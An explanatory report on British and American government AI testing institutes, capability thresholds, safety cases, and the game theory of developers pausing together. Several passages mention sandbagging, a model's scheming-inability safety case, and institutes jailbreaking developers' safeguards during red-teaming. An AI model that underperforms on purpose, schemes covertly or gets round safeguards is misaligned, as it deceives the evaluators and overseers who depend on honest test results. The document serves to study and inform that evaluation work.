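# Shared government AI testers and coordination between developers at capability thresholds

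## Who are the shared testers, and what is a capability threshold?

Since 2024, government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested some of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models, often before their public release. The two main institutes are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and a center inside the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), best known as CAISI. Both are *shared testers*, meaning they test models from competing companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their staff can compare unreleased models from rival companies, which the companies ordinarily cannot do themselves.

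Several of the same companies have said publicly they will add safeguards, or stop, if a model becomes able to do certain dangerous things. When more than one reaches that point at about the same time, a shared tester may be the first outside party to know.

### Tests, threat models and thresholds

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses "frontier AI" for highly capable general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a model stops being a frontier model as newer models overtake it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was a frontier model when UK AISI evaluated its hacking ability in spring 2026.

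A *dangerous-capability test* measures whether a model can do something harmful or help a person do it. Testers can't try a model on a real power station, so they use stand-ins. In early 2026 UK AISI tested how well seven language models could carry out a long sequence of attack steps on two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. A simpler stand-in is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Testers can also compare people who have a model's help with people who do not, to measure the difference it makes, called "uplift". The methods for uplift studies are still unsettled, and NIST has a draft guide to them open for public comment until February 22, 2027.

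Any such score is best read as a lower bound. Limited computing can hide an ability, and UK AISI has found that raising the cap on how much AI agents may use changes the capability that testers measure. Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also hide an ability, as can sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) suggests training the model directly on examples of the task as a stricter check. If the model still can't do the task, that is strong evidence that it lacks the ability, at least for the methods that the examples cover.

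Testers choose their tasks based on a *threat model*, an account of who could use an AI model to do what harm, and by which steps. UK AISI's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* describes a threat model in terms of an actor, a means of harm and a target. One of its examples is a person without technical expertise who uses the AI model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. In May 2026, Cybersecurity Dive quoted Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, as saying that "capability assessments are only as good as the threat models behind them." Two testers who start from different threat models can examine the same AI model and disagree about whether it is dangerous, even if neither makes a mistake in the testing.

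A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. Clymer and colleagues give an early example from Anthropic, which committed to specific measures to secure its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) if its systems became able to survive and replicate on the internet. The reasoning is that the systems are probably safe if they cannot replicate by themselves, or if the company has secured the weights and monitors what the systems do on its own servers.

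Developers publish their thresholds in documents called safety frameworks. According to Buhl and colleagues, sixteen companies had promised one by October 2024 and four had published one. Each company writes its own, so crossing a threshold can mean different things at different companies. Governments have been slower to set common levels. At a 2024 meeting in Seoul, a group of countries including Britain agreed to develop thresholds together, and that November UK AISI described the work as still underway. The United States has since taken a separate approach to hacking. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2, 2026, directs agencies to build a classified benchmark and set a level of cyber ability above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models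 qualify. Covered models are eligible for a voluntary scheme that gives the government early access. The order does not call for their developers to add safeguards or stop, so the level is not a capability threshold in the developers' sense.

### The inability argument, and how it ends

In a *safety case*, a developer argues step by step, with evidence, that its system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. Britain's nuclear industry was the first to adopt the practice formally, in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into an objective, an argument, the evidence for the argument and the scope within which it holds. Their example objective for an AI system is to keep the chance of causing an event with a thousand or more deaths below one in ten million per year. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until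 the developer's argument persuades them otherwise.

The simplest safety case for an AI model rests on an *inability argument*, the claim that the model is safe because it cannot cause a catastrophe. Clymer and colleagues compare the model to a robber and the catastrophe to the theft of a diamond, which is safe in this case because the robber is an infant.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could make this argument for hacking. The developer first breaks the total risk down into threat models and picks out the easiest, because a model that fails at the easiest harmful actions will very probably fail at harder ones. It then chooses capture-the-flag tasks to represent each threat model, and uses experts or baseline experiments to justify the choice. Finally, it runs the tests and explains why the results are credible, including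 why neither sandbagging nor half-hearted testing accounts for a low score. If every step holds, the model's failure on the tasks supports the conclusion that it adds no unacceptable risk of that kind. UK AISI says that anyone who cites capability tests to show that a model is safe is already making this argument, usually without spelling it out.

Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes the argument. To cause such harm, a model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness, roughly an understanding of its own circumstances. Google DeepMind argued from tests on proxy tasks that the model lacked at least one of these abilities. The argument therefore depends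 on whether the harm requires both abilities and whether the proxy tasks measure them, and outsiders can inspect both claims.

Once a model crosses the threshold by passing the tests that stood in for the dangerous act, its developer can no longer argue that the model is unable to do it. *Safety Cases* and *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) both treat this as a matter of time for sufficiently advanced systems. Even before a model crosses the threshold, UK AISI advises that confidence in the argument should fall as scores get closer, because doubts about the tests, the threshold's placement and sandbagging matter more there. Buhl and colleagues' illustration therefore leaves a margin for a year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software, and for some further training. When a model uses up the margin, the developer must write a new safety case.

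Three other arguments could replace the inability argument. The first relies on controls such as monitoring and restricted access, as when the robber is an adult but in jail. The second relies on evidence that the model reliably behaves as intended, as when the robber is free but honest. The third relies on the word of a trusted AI adviser, as when the head of the security firm vouches for the diamond. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through these arguments in roughly that order. All three require more evidence than a model failing a test. A control argument needs working safeguards and people trying hard to break them, and Buhl and colleagues conceded in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of much more dangerous systems. Developers still need some inability claims. UK AISI notes that a developer who relies on safeguards against criminal users must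 also show that the model could not cause the harm on its own initiative. And a model that has crossed a threshold for hacking may remain well short of one for biological weapons.

Suppose three developers cross a hacking threshold within a few weeks. Each loses its simplest safety argument and must spend money or accept a delay to replace it, without knowing whether the other two will do the same. A developer that waits risks losing customers to one that doesn't. If one institute has tested all three models, it knows that the developers are in the same position, which none of them can establish alone.

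### The institutes and their access

The British and American governments each announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The Press and Journal reported that companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed that month, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, to a voluntary scheme that would let such institutes test new models before release. UK AISI had begun these tests by February 2024.

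On April 1, 2024, the two governments signed a memorandum to cooperate. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) lists the memorandum's main elements: a shared approach to evaluating models, at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model, possible staff exchanges, and information sharing in line with national law and contracts. Sharing is subject to contracts, so an institute's agreement with a developer could limit what it may pass to its partner. Later that year, the institutes went beyond publicly accessible models and published joint pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December.

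Both institutes have since changed their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* tied its work to weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and ruled out bias and freedom of speech as subjects. In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, restructured the American institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (House Science Committee, 2026). It stayed within NIST. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), following an executive order of September 29, 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the new name doesn't indicate how capable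 the models are. CAISI, the name under which the center signed its latest agreements with developers, is the most convenient label for all three periods.

CAISI's first access agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 29, 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, they gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after public release, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart. On May 5, 2026, CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that the two older agreements continued under updated terms, so CAISI then had agreements with five developers. UK AISI has announced collaborations with all of them except xAI, and its partnership with Microsoft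 also dates from May 5, 2026.

CAISI has deeper access to models than an ordinary customer does. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. This keeps refusals from hiding what a model can do. Staff from other parts of government may take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were then unreleased. *Pre-deployment testing* of this kind happens before public release, but not necessarily before the developer starts using the model internally.

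These testing arrangements are all voluntary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the 2024 memoranda as not legally binding, and UK AISI calls its work with the same two companies voluntary collaboration. As publicly described, neither institute's agreements give it a veto over release, though *US to evaluate upcoming models* notes that the US administration did not disclose the details of the 2026 agreements or what controls it might want after a bad result. The June 2026 executive order invites developers to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and states that nothing in that section of the order authorizes a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement.

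The developers also have their own body, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit through which leading AI companies share safety information and draft common practices. It gives competing developers common threat models, so that they can at least mean the same thing by a dangerous capability.

### Coordination, alignment of releases, or borrowed legitimacy

When a dangerous capability arrives at several companies at once, does shared testing help them to pause, or to add safeguards, together?

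Shared testers may help developers coordinate. A developer willing to wait if its rivals do needs some assurance that they will. A tester with access to all of them could provide the starting point by making it common knowledge that the capability has arrived, meaning that every developer knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Some critics think the same tests lead developers to release at around the same time, because a developer that learns how close its rivals are may hurry, and a test that everyone takes shortly before launch can become just another step in a launch schedule. Other critics worry more that a model released after a government test can look government-approved, and so gain unearned legitimacy, even though the institute had no power to block it.

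Each of these answers may be partly true. The same test could help two developers hold back, make a third think it has to hurry, and reassure a public that never learns the results.

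## Why would developers need common knowledge to hold back together?

A developer deciding whether to hold back a dangerous model has to guess what its rivals will do, and each rival has to make the same guess about it. Philosophers and economists have studied such problems since the 1960s, usually through examples involving generals, protesters or couples separated in a department store. Much of their work concerns what each party knows about what the others know.

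Call it *holding* when a developer delays a release or first adds costly safeguards, and *releasing* when it goes ahead without them.

### Private, mutual and common knowledge

Two imaginary developers, Ash and Birch, have newest models that have both crossed a threshold for hacking. On Monday a shared tester tells Ash about both models, which gives Ash private knowledge. On Tuesday the tester tells Birch the same thing in a separate meeting. The result is now *mutual knowledge* because both companies know it, but each may still think that it alone has heard. On Wednesday the tester announces the result to both in one room. It is now *common knowledge*, because Ash knows that Birch knows, Birch knows that Ash knows that Birch knows, and so on without end. Aumann (1976) defined the idea mathematically in *Agreeing to Disagree* and gave a similar example, in which an event becomes common knowledge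 if two people are present when it happens and see each other there.

The companies learn nothing new about the models from Wednesday's announcement, but it can still change what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* illustrates this with a puzzle about a picnic. Two diners have barbecue sauce on their faces, and each can see the other's face but not her own. The cook announces that at least one person is messy and says he will keep ringing a bell until the messy ones have wiped their faces. Both diners already knew that someone was messy. At the first ring, neither moves. Each then reasons that if the other had seen a clean face, she would have known that she was the messy one and wiped her face. Each concludes that her own face must be messy, and both wipe their faces at the second ring. Before the announcement, neither could have learned anything from seeing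 the other sit still.

Lewis's *Convention*, a philosophical study from 1969, showed that a few conditions generate the whole endless list of "she knows that I know", so nobody has to work through it. There must be a public event, such as the announcement, that everyone has reason to believe took place. It must give each person reason to believe both that the others have noticed it and that the fact in question is true. If the parties also know that they share background information and standards of reasoning, every further level follows. That last condition is demanding for rival companies, which may draw different conclusions from the same test score. Lewis later called the term "common knowledge" unfortunate, because what a group believes in this way may be false. For example, everyone may see a low test score and conclude that a model lacks an ability that the testers only failed to bring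 out.

In *Rational Ritual*, Chwe (2001) applied the idea to ceremonies, advertising and protest. His simplest example is email. A message sent by carbon copy and one sent by blind carbon copy can reach the same people, but only the carbon copy lets them see who else received it. Egypt's government made use of this difference after Anwar el-Sadat's attempt to raise the price of bread in 1977 led to major riots. It gradually made the loaves smaller and quietly replaced some of the wheat flour with corn flour. Any buyer could notice a smaller loaf without knowing how many others had noticed, whereas everyone would have known about a price rise.

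Chwe's account has some experimental support. CASBS, a research center at Stanford, describes a study in which the researcher Arias played a radio soap opera to villagers. People who heard it alone at home did not significantly change their attitudes to violence against women, but the program had an effect when it was played over the village loudspeaker or at community meetings. However, listening in company may change people for other reasons, and villagers' attitudes are very different from companies' release decisions.

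### When holding back pays

Suppose Ash and Birch must each decide without seeing the other's choice. The numbers below stand for how good each outcome is for each company, all things considered.

| | Birch holds | Birch releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Ash holds** | Ash 4, Birch 4 | Ash 0, Birch 3 |
| **Ash releases** | Ash 3, Birch 0 | Ash 2, Birch 2 |

This is an *assurance game*, in which each company prefers to hold if it is confident enough that the other will. Both companies do best when both hold. But both releasing is also stable, because a company that expects its rival to release gets 2 by releasing and 0 by holding.

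Let *p* be Ash's estimate of the chance that Birch holds. Ash can expect 4*p* from holding and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from releasing. Holding is at least as good when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, which means *p* ≥ 2/3. If Ash is only 60% sure that Birch will hold, it expects 2.4 from holding and 2.6 from releasing, so it will release even though it would most like both to hold.

Compared with releasing, holding gains Ash 1 if Birch also holds and loses it 2 if Birch releases, which is why Ash needs to be at least two-thirds sure that Birch will hold. If a lone release were worth 3.5, the gain from holding would shrink to 0.5 and Ash would need to be 80% sure.

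Birch is making the same calculation about Ash. So Ash has to ask whether Birch is confident enough that Ash will hold back, which depends on what Birch thinks Ash thinks of Birch, and so on. Hearing privately that Birch knows the test result doesn't settle this for Ash, because Birch may not know that Ash has heard. In Chwe's version of the problem, two co-workers are on a crowded bus when a friend shouts to them to get off for a drink. Each is willing to get off only if the other does. One sees the other look up at the shout but stays on the bus because he can't tell whether the other has seen him. If they had made eye contact, both would have got off.

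### When it never pays

Suppose instead that a company that releases alone gets 5 rather than 3, perhaps because a few months' lead would win it customers for years. If Ash is certain that Birch will hold, releasing gives Ash 5 and holding gives it 4. If Ash is certain that Birch will release, releasing gives it 2 and holding gives it 0. Releasing is better whatever probability Ash assigns to Birch holding, because 4*p* would reach 2 + 3*p* only at an impossible probability of 2. Both companies therefore release and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by holding.

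This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, and common knowledge of the danger does not solve it. Even if Ash and Birch heard the same result in the same room and agreed that a joint hold would be better for both, each would still do better by releasing. Chwe likewise argues that people in a coordination problem need only the right knowledge of one another, while free riders need a different motive, such as a legal or social penalty or the fear that others won't cooperate with them next time. In the example, a penalty of 2 for releasing alone would bring the payoff for doing so back down from 5 to 3 and restore the assurance game.

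Penalties need cooperation too. Chwe points out that people usually want to help punish free riders only if others do, so they have to solve a coordination problem before the sanctions can exist. Common knowledge can help them solve it, even if it can't directly get developers to hold back.

Promises are especially weak when companies would have to hold back at different times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells David Hume's story of two farmers who need each other's help with the harvest but whose corn ripens at different times. The farmer whose corn ripens later reasons that once she has helped, her neighbor will have no reason to return the favor. So neither helps the other, and both lose part of their crop. Developers could be in the same position if Ash's model crossed a threshold in March and Birch's in June. Birch would want Ash to wait in the spring, but by June Birch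 would already have had the benefit of Ash's waiting.

### Which game are developers in?

The value of common knowledge depends on whether a company would rather release alone or hold back together with its rivals. Releasing alone is more attractive to a company that has a long commercial lead or believes somebody else would bear the damage. It is less attractive to a company that expects to pay for an accident itself, or expects an accident anywhere to bring strict rules for the whole industry. Outsiders can't observe any of this directly, and a company that would rather release alone (a prisoner's dilemma) has reason to talk as if it would rather hold back together (an assurance game), because it gains most by releasing while its rivals hold back.

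Scholars of protest have had the same argument. According to Chwe, a usage dating back to Mancur Olson reserves the term "collective action problem" for free riding, in which each person prefers to leave the effort to others. Dennis Chong and others reply that protest is better described as coordination, because many people do want to march if enough others will. People who hope that a shared test result alone will lead companies to pause assume that companies resemble Chong's marchers, while those who think only a law or an enforceable contract could do it assume that companies resemble free riders. If companies do resemble free riders, a shared result could even make things worse if it showed a company how close its rivals were.

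Developers can face a coordination problem even if some are more willing to hold back than others. Chwe describes a protest with militants who will join even a small crowd, moderates who will join only a large one, and hangers-on who don't care about the cause. This is still a coordination problem as long as nobody becomes less willing to join when more people do. A developer that would release regardless of what the others did could keep several others from holding back together, even if they wanted to, because each would have to take that release into account.

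### The electronic mail game

Suppose that Ash and Birch are in the assurance game but never meet, and have to rely on messages. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed how badly coordination can fail in this situation. In his game, two players want to coordinate, but the best action depends on a fact that only one of them learns, and any message between them may get lost. The argument runs as follows with developers as the players.

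1. Beforehand, the odds that the dangerous capability has arrived are even. The tester tells only Ash. If there is no danger, both companies prefer to release whatever the other does. If there is, the payoffs are those in the table, and Ash's computer sends Birch a message. Birch's computer automatically confirms it, Ash's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has a 1% chance of that.
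2. Suppose Birch has received nothing. It is 99% likely that there was nothing to report, so Birch releases.
3. Suppose Ash has sent its message and received no confirmation. Either the message got lost, or it arrived and the confirmation got lost. The message is slightly more likely to be the one that went missing (50.25%), because a confirmation can only get lost if the message has arrived. If the message is missing, Birch releases, as in step 2. The chance that Birch holds is therefore below one half, well short of the two-thirds that Ash needs. Ash releases, although it knows about the danger.
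4. Suppose Birch has received the message and confirmed it, but heard nothing more. By the same arithmetic its confirmation probably got lost, and in that case Ash releases, as in step 3. So Birch releases too.

The same argument applies to every longer chain of confirmations. After any finite number of them, each company knows that the other knows that it knows, and so on for many levels, yet both still release. A more reliable network would not help, because the chance that a player's last message is the missing one stays above half however rarely messages get lost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* gives this chance as 1/(2 − ε), where ε is the chance that each message gets lost.

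Rubinstein thought this result clashed with common sense, since one would expect somebody who had seen 17 confirmations to act on them. He suggested that it looks paradoxical because people don't ordinarily reason by mathematical induction. Executives would not follow the chain through dozens of steps either, but the first steps are easier to believe. A company that has warned its rival and heard nothing back has good reason to doubt that the rival is holding back.

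### How much belief is enough?

Real announcements can always be lost or misheard, so strict common knowledge may be unattainable. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, proposed a weaker condition called *common p-belief*. A fact is common *p*-belief when every party believes it with probability at least *p*, believes with probability at least *p* that every party does so, and so on. When *p* is high enough, the parties can coordinate almost as well as they could with common knowledge.

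Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, explain how strong common belief must be, using two generals who must attack together or not at all. A joint attack is worth 1 to each general, a failed attack costs *M*, and staying in camp is worth 0. A joint attack is possible if the generals have common *p*-belief that the enemy is unprepared, where *p* is *M*/(*M* + 1). In the developers' game, holding can gain 1 or lose 2, so *M* is 2 and *p* is 2/3, the same figure as before. The chain of confirmations fails because no number of messages produces common *p*-belief for any *p* of 1/2 or more.

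A single message with no confirmation works better than a chain of confirmations. Suppose Ash and Birch expect each other to follow a simple rule: Ash holds if it has sent a warning, and Birch holds if it has received one. Ash can never be certain that the warning arrived, but it needs only two-thirds confidence, so the rule works as long as at least two warnings in three get through. With the chain, a 1% failure rate was enough to prevent coordination, because each confirmation gives its sender another reply to wait for, and a missing reply becomes a reason to back out.

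Morris and Shin found two other ways for the generals to coordinate. The first is to bind themselves to a plan before sending any messages, which lets them coordinate nearly every time, even over the long chain. Several schemes for a coordinated pause rely on advance promises for a similar reason. The second is to remove the conflict of interest, so that an attack by one general alone is as bad for the general who stayed behind as for the one who attacked.

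In the developers' game, that would mean a lone release left both companies with 0, for instance because the resulting accident ruined the whole industry. Ash would then need to be only one-third sure of Birch. Once the required confidence falls below one half, communication matters much less. Morris and Shin report that if the parties start from the same probabilities, and a fact has a chance δ of being false, it is common *p*-belief with probability at least 1 − δ(1 − *p*)/(1 − 2*p*), under any system of communication. If both companies began 95% sure of the danger, it would be common one-third-belief at least 90% of the time. The formula gives no such guarantee when the required confidence is two-thirds. An announcement from a shared tester is therefore most useful to companies that would like to hold back together but could still profit at each other's expense.

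CAISI has agreements with five developers, and larger groups face a further difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model of Chwe's that illustrates it. Suppose four developers will each hold back only if at least three of the four do, and each knows the willingness of its direct contacts only. If all four are willing and their contacts form a square, each knows of three willing developers, counting itself, but none holds back. One developer, Ash, knows that Birch is willing but knows nothing about Birch's other contact. If that company were unwilling, Birch would know of only two willing developers and would release, so Ash can't rely on Birch to hold back. If the same four links instead connect three developers to one another and the fourth to just one of them, the three can hold back, because their willingness is common knowledge among them.

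A tester that briefs each company separately does not connect the companies to each other. Meetings among only some of them may not be enough either. In *Faulty Communication*, Morris (2000) found that Rubinstein's result can still hold with more than two players who meet publicly but never all together.

### Four things developers would need to know

To hold back together, developers would need common knowledge, or a high enough degree of common belief, about the test result, what it means, the agreed response and whether the others are complying.

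A shared test can make its result common knowledge if the tester announces it to all the developers and they can see one another receive it. If the tester reports to each developer in confidence, they have mutual knowledge at best, meaning that each knows the result but not necessarily that the others know it.

The meaning of a score is harder to make common knowledge, because whether the score indicates danger depends on a threat model and a judgment about what it predicts. Aumann proved that if two people start from the same probabilities, and their current estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal, even if they rest on different evidence. In his example, two people toss a coin of unknown bias. One tosses it once, gets heads, and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. The other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other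 their estimates, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. But three heads in four tosses also gives 2/3. If neither knows how often the other has tossed, they can't work out the evidence from an estimate, and they may have to exchange revised estimates several times before they agree. Similarly, a developer that hears only a tester's verdict can't tell how much testing it is based on.

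Aumann's theorem also assumes that people start with the same prior beliefs. Aumann conceded that people who respect each other do strongly disagree about probabilities, and reported the psychologist Amos Tversky's suggestion that people may disregard unpleasant information. A company with a launch date would have a motive to do so. A tester that explains its methods and threat model can narrow disagreements between companies, but it can't give them the same prior beliefs.

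Developers need an agreed response as well as a test. Even when the danger is common knowledge, both releasing remains a stable outcome of the assurance game, so developers need some reason to expect that both will hold back. They also need a simple rule. Morris and Shin show that when people choose from a continuous range, common *p*-belief is not enough even for *p* very close to 1, and the best the parties can do is act the same way whatever they have learned. By that reasoning, "stop or don't stop" is a much safer agreement than a pause whose length varies with the severity of the result.

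The rule should include a start date known to everyone. This would remove a problem shown in another of Morris and Shin's examples, where the message always arrives, either at once or after a short delay, but the generals have no synchronized clocks. Each waits until the other is sure to have started, so neither ever attacks.

Compliance is the last step and lasts the longest. Companies can see a rival's public release, but they can't easily see whether it has stopped training a model or restricted its use by staff, and a test done before the agreement can't show this. The two-thirds threshold in the assurance game is how sure a company must be that the other will hold. Suppose Ash gives a 90% chance to each of four steps, assuming the earlier ones happen: Birch has heard the result, reads it the same way, accepts the agreed response, and keeps to it. Ash is then about 66% sure that Birch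 will hold, just under two-thirds, so it releases. If a joint announcement removes the doubt about whether Birch has heard, the figure rises to 73%, and Ash holds.

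## What do government tests let developers know about one another?

The tested developer hears the result in private, and its rivals see it later on a government website, if the institute that ran the test publishes it at all. Neither institute has described a meeting like the imaginary one on Wednesday, where Ash and Birch heard a test result together.

### The path of a test result

Suppose a developer gives an unreleased model to both UK AISI and CAISI. The result then passes through five steps.

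1. The developer hands over the model. Rivals know from public announcements that such tests happen, but only the developer and the institutes need to know that this one is under way.
2. The institutes run the tests, perhaps at the same time as tests of rivals' unreleased models.
3. The institutes give the developer their first findings. Among the developers, the result is still private knowledge.
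4. The developer releases the model and may mention the tests. It becomes common knowledge that they took place, but the result does not.
5. The institutes publish a report. Every developer can read it and can expect the others to read it, so the published figures come close to common knowledge. Whatever the institutes leave out stays private.

Mutual knowledge can arise before the fifth step without anyone breaching confidentiality. Suppose Ash and Birch each learn privately that their own model can complete a simulated cyberattack. Both then know that at least one advanced model can do it, but neither knows that the other knows. Publishing either model's result would change that, as the cook's announcement did at the picnic.

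### The joint tests of 2024

The first two joint reports followed this path closely. CAISI, then called US AISI, and UK AISI tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gave Anthropic their findings before it released the model on October 22, 2024. The institutes published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* four weeks after the release. OpenAI also received their findings on its o1 model before releasing it on December 5, and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* came out 13 days later.

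In the meantime, rivals could learn little except that the tests had happened. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* mentioned the joint testing. OpenAI also mentioned joint testing in the o1 system card, which describes the model's safety tests, but said the institutes' evaluations were "not included in this report".

The institutes ran separate tests of hacking, biology, and software and AI development. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they also tried to break the safeguards. Some tests consisted of questions with known answers. In others, the model worked as an agent, using software tools and seeing the result of each action before choosing the next, until it finished the task or ran out of steps. In CAISI's hacking test of o1, each model had ten attempts at each of 40 public capture-the-flag challenges. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) counted a challenge as solved if at least one attempt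 succeeded. Experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped by reading records of the attempts.

The institutes compared the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its predecessor and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. They compared o1 with all four of those models.

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
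|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI: public hacking challenges solved | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK AISI: "apprentice" hacking challenges solved | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |
| CAISI: improving a machine-learning model (100% = the most that humans achieved) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK AISI: software engineering tasks solved | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK AISI: general reasoning tasks solved | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

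The apprentice figure for o1 comes from the technical report. The institutes' summary page gives 36%, which would put o1 ten percentage points behind the best comparison model rather than level with it.

In biology, CAISI found both models roughly comparable to the others, and both improved when it gave them specialist software. Both institutes got around the versions of Sonnet's safeguards that they tested. CAISI mostly used jailbreaks (inputs that defeat a model's safeguards) that were already public.

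The November report let OpenAI see how its models compared with Anthropic's newest one in tests run by an outside body. The December report gave Anthropic the same kind of comparison. But the comparison models were all already available to the public, so neither report could show a company what its rival was about to launch.

The institutes also warned that the comparison behind the rankings "cannot provide a reliable comparison of capabilities". One reason, given in the technical report on Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), is that they had tuned their agent software particularly for the two Claude models.

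The two rounds' results are also inconsistent with each other. The December round compared o1 with the four models that had appeared in November, yet the best score among those four rose from 36% to 46% on the apprentice challenges and fell from 57% to 49% on the machine-learning task. The institutes may not have run every model on every test, and they changed their agent software between rounds to suit o1. Whatever the cause, a developer could not safely combine the two reports into one ranking.

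### The safeguard tests of 2025

In 2025 the institutes spent months helping Anthropic and OpenAI find weaknesses in their safeguards. This work matters as much as capability testing for developers trying to coordinate, because a company that promises to add safeguards needs to know whether its rivals' safeguards work.

Both companies described the work on September 12, 2025. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the institutes attacked several versions of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release. Anthropic gave the institutes versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, along with internal documents and the classifiers' live scores. The teams were in touch daily during critical periods. After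 one broadly effective attack, Anthropic redesigned its safeguards because patching that attack alone would have left them open to similar ones.

OpenAI began working with UK AISI in May 2025 on safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the teams met about once a week. UK AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and UK AISI would attack again. UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In July CAISI separately found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and combined them with another kind of attack. The combined attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

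UK AISI and NIST each confirmed the collaborations and referred readers to the companies' posts, which described what each company had fixed. Those accounts are of limited use to a rival. OpenAI reported UK AISI's view that the safeguards had become substantially stronger, but neither company published a score showing how hard its safeguards were to break. The institutes had also tested different things at each company. UK AISI may have been able to compare the two companies' safeguards against biological misuse, but Anthropic and OpenAI could not do so from what they had published.

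An institute that breaks one company's safeguards could try the same method on another's. The second company would then get some of the benefit of the first test without being told where the method came from. Neither company mentions whether this happened.

### One simulated attack, several developers

In 2026 UK AISI published results for competing models on the same simulated cyberattack. The test, called "The Last Ones" (TLO), uses a copy of a small corporate network with about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with a foothold and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write.

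Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model was the first to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks. By early May, UK AISI had reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* then gave the GPT-5.5 result alongside one for a newer version of Mythos Preview.

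The next model was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot was not one of the five developers with CAISI agreements, and it had already released the model when the institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on July 23, 2026.

| Model | Developer | Complete solutions of TLO | Average steps completed (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 0 of 10 | 16 |
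| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | Anthropic | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Anthropic | 6 of 10 | not stated |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 3 of 10 | not stated |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 1 of 10 | 17 |

By July, four publicly released closed-weight models (models whose developers keep the weights private) had solved TLO. The best two solved it in six and seven of ten attempts. The most capable American models completed 28.5 steps on average.

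The institutes also tested whether Kimi K3 could build a working attack from each of 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It scored 32%, while The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. Those models reached the most serious stage, running code of the attacker's choice, on an average of 20 flaws, but Kimi K3 never reached it. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

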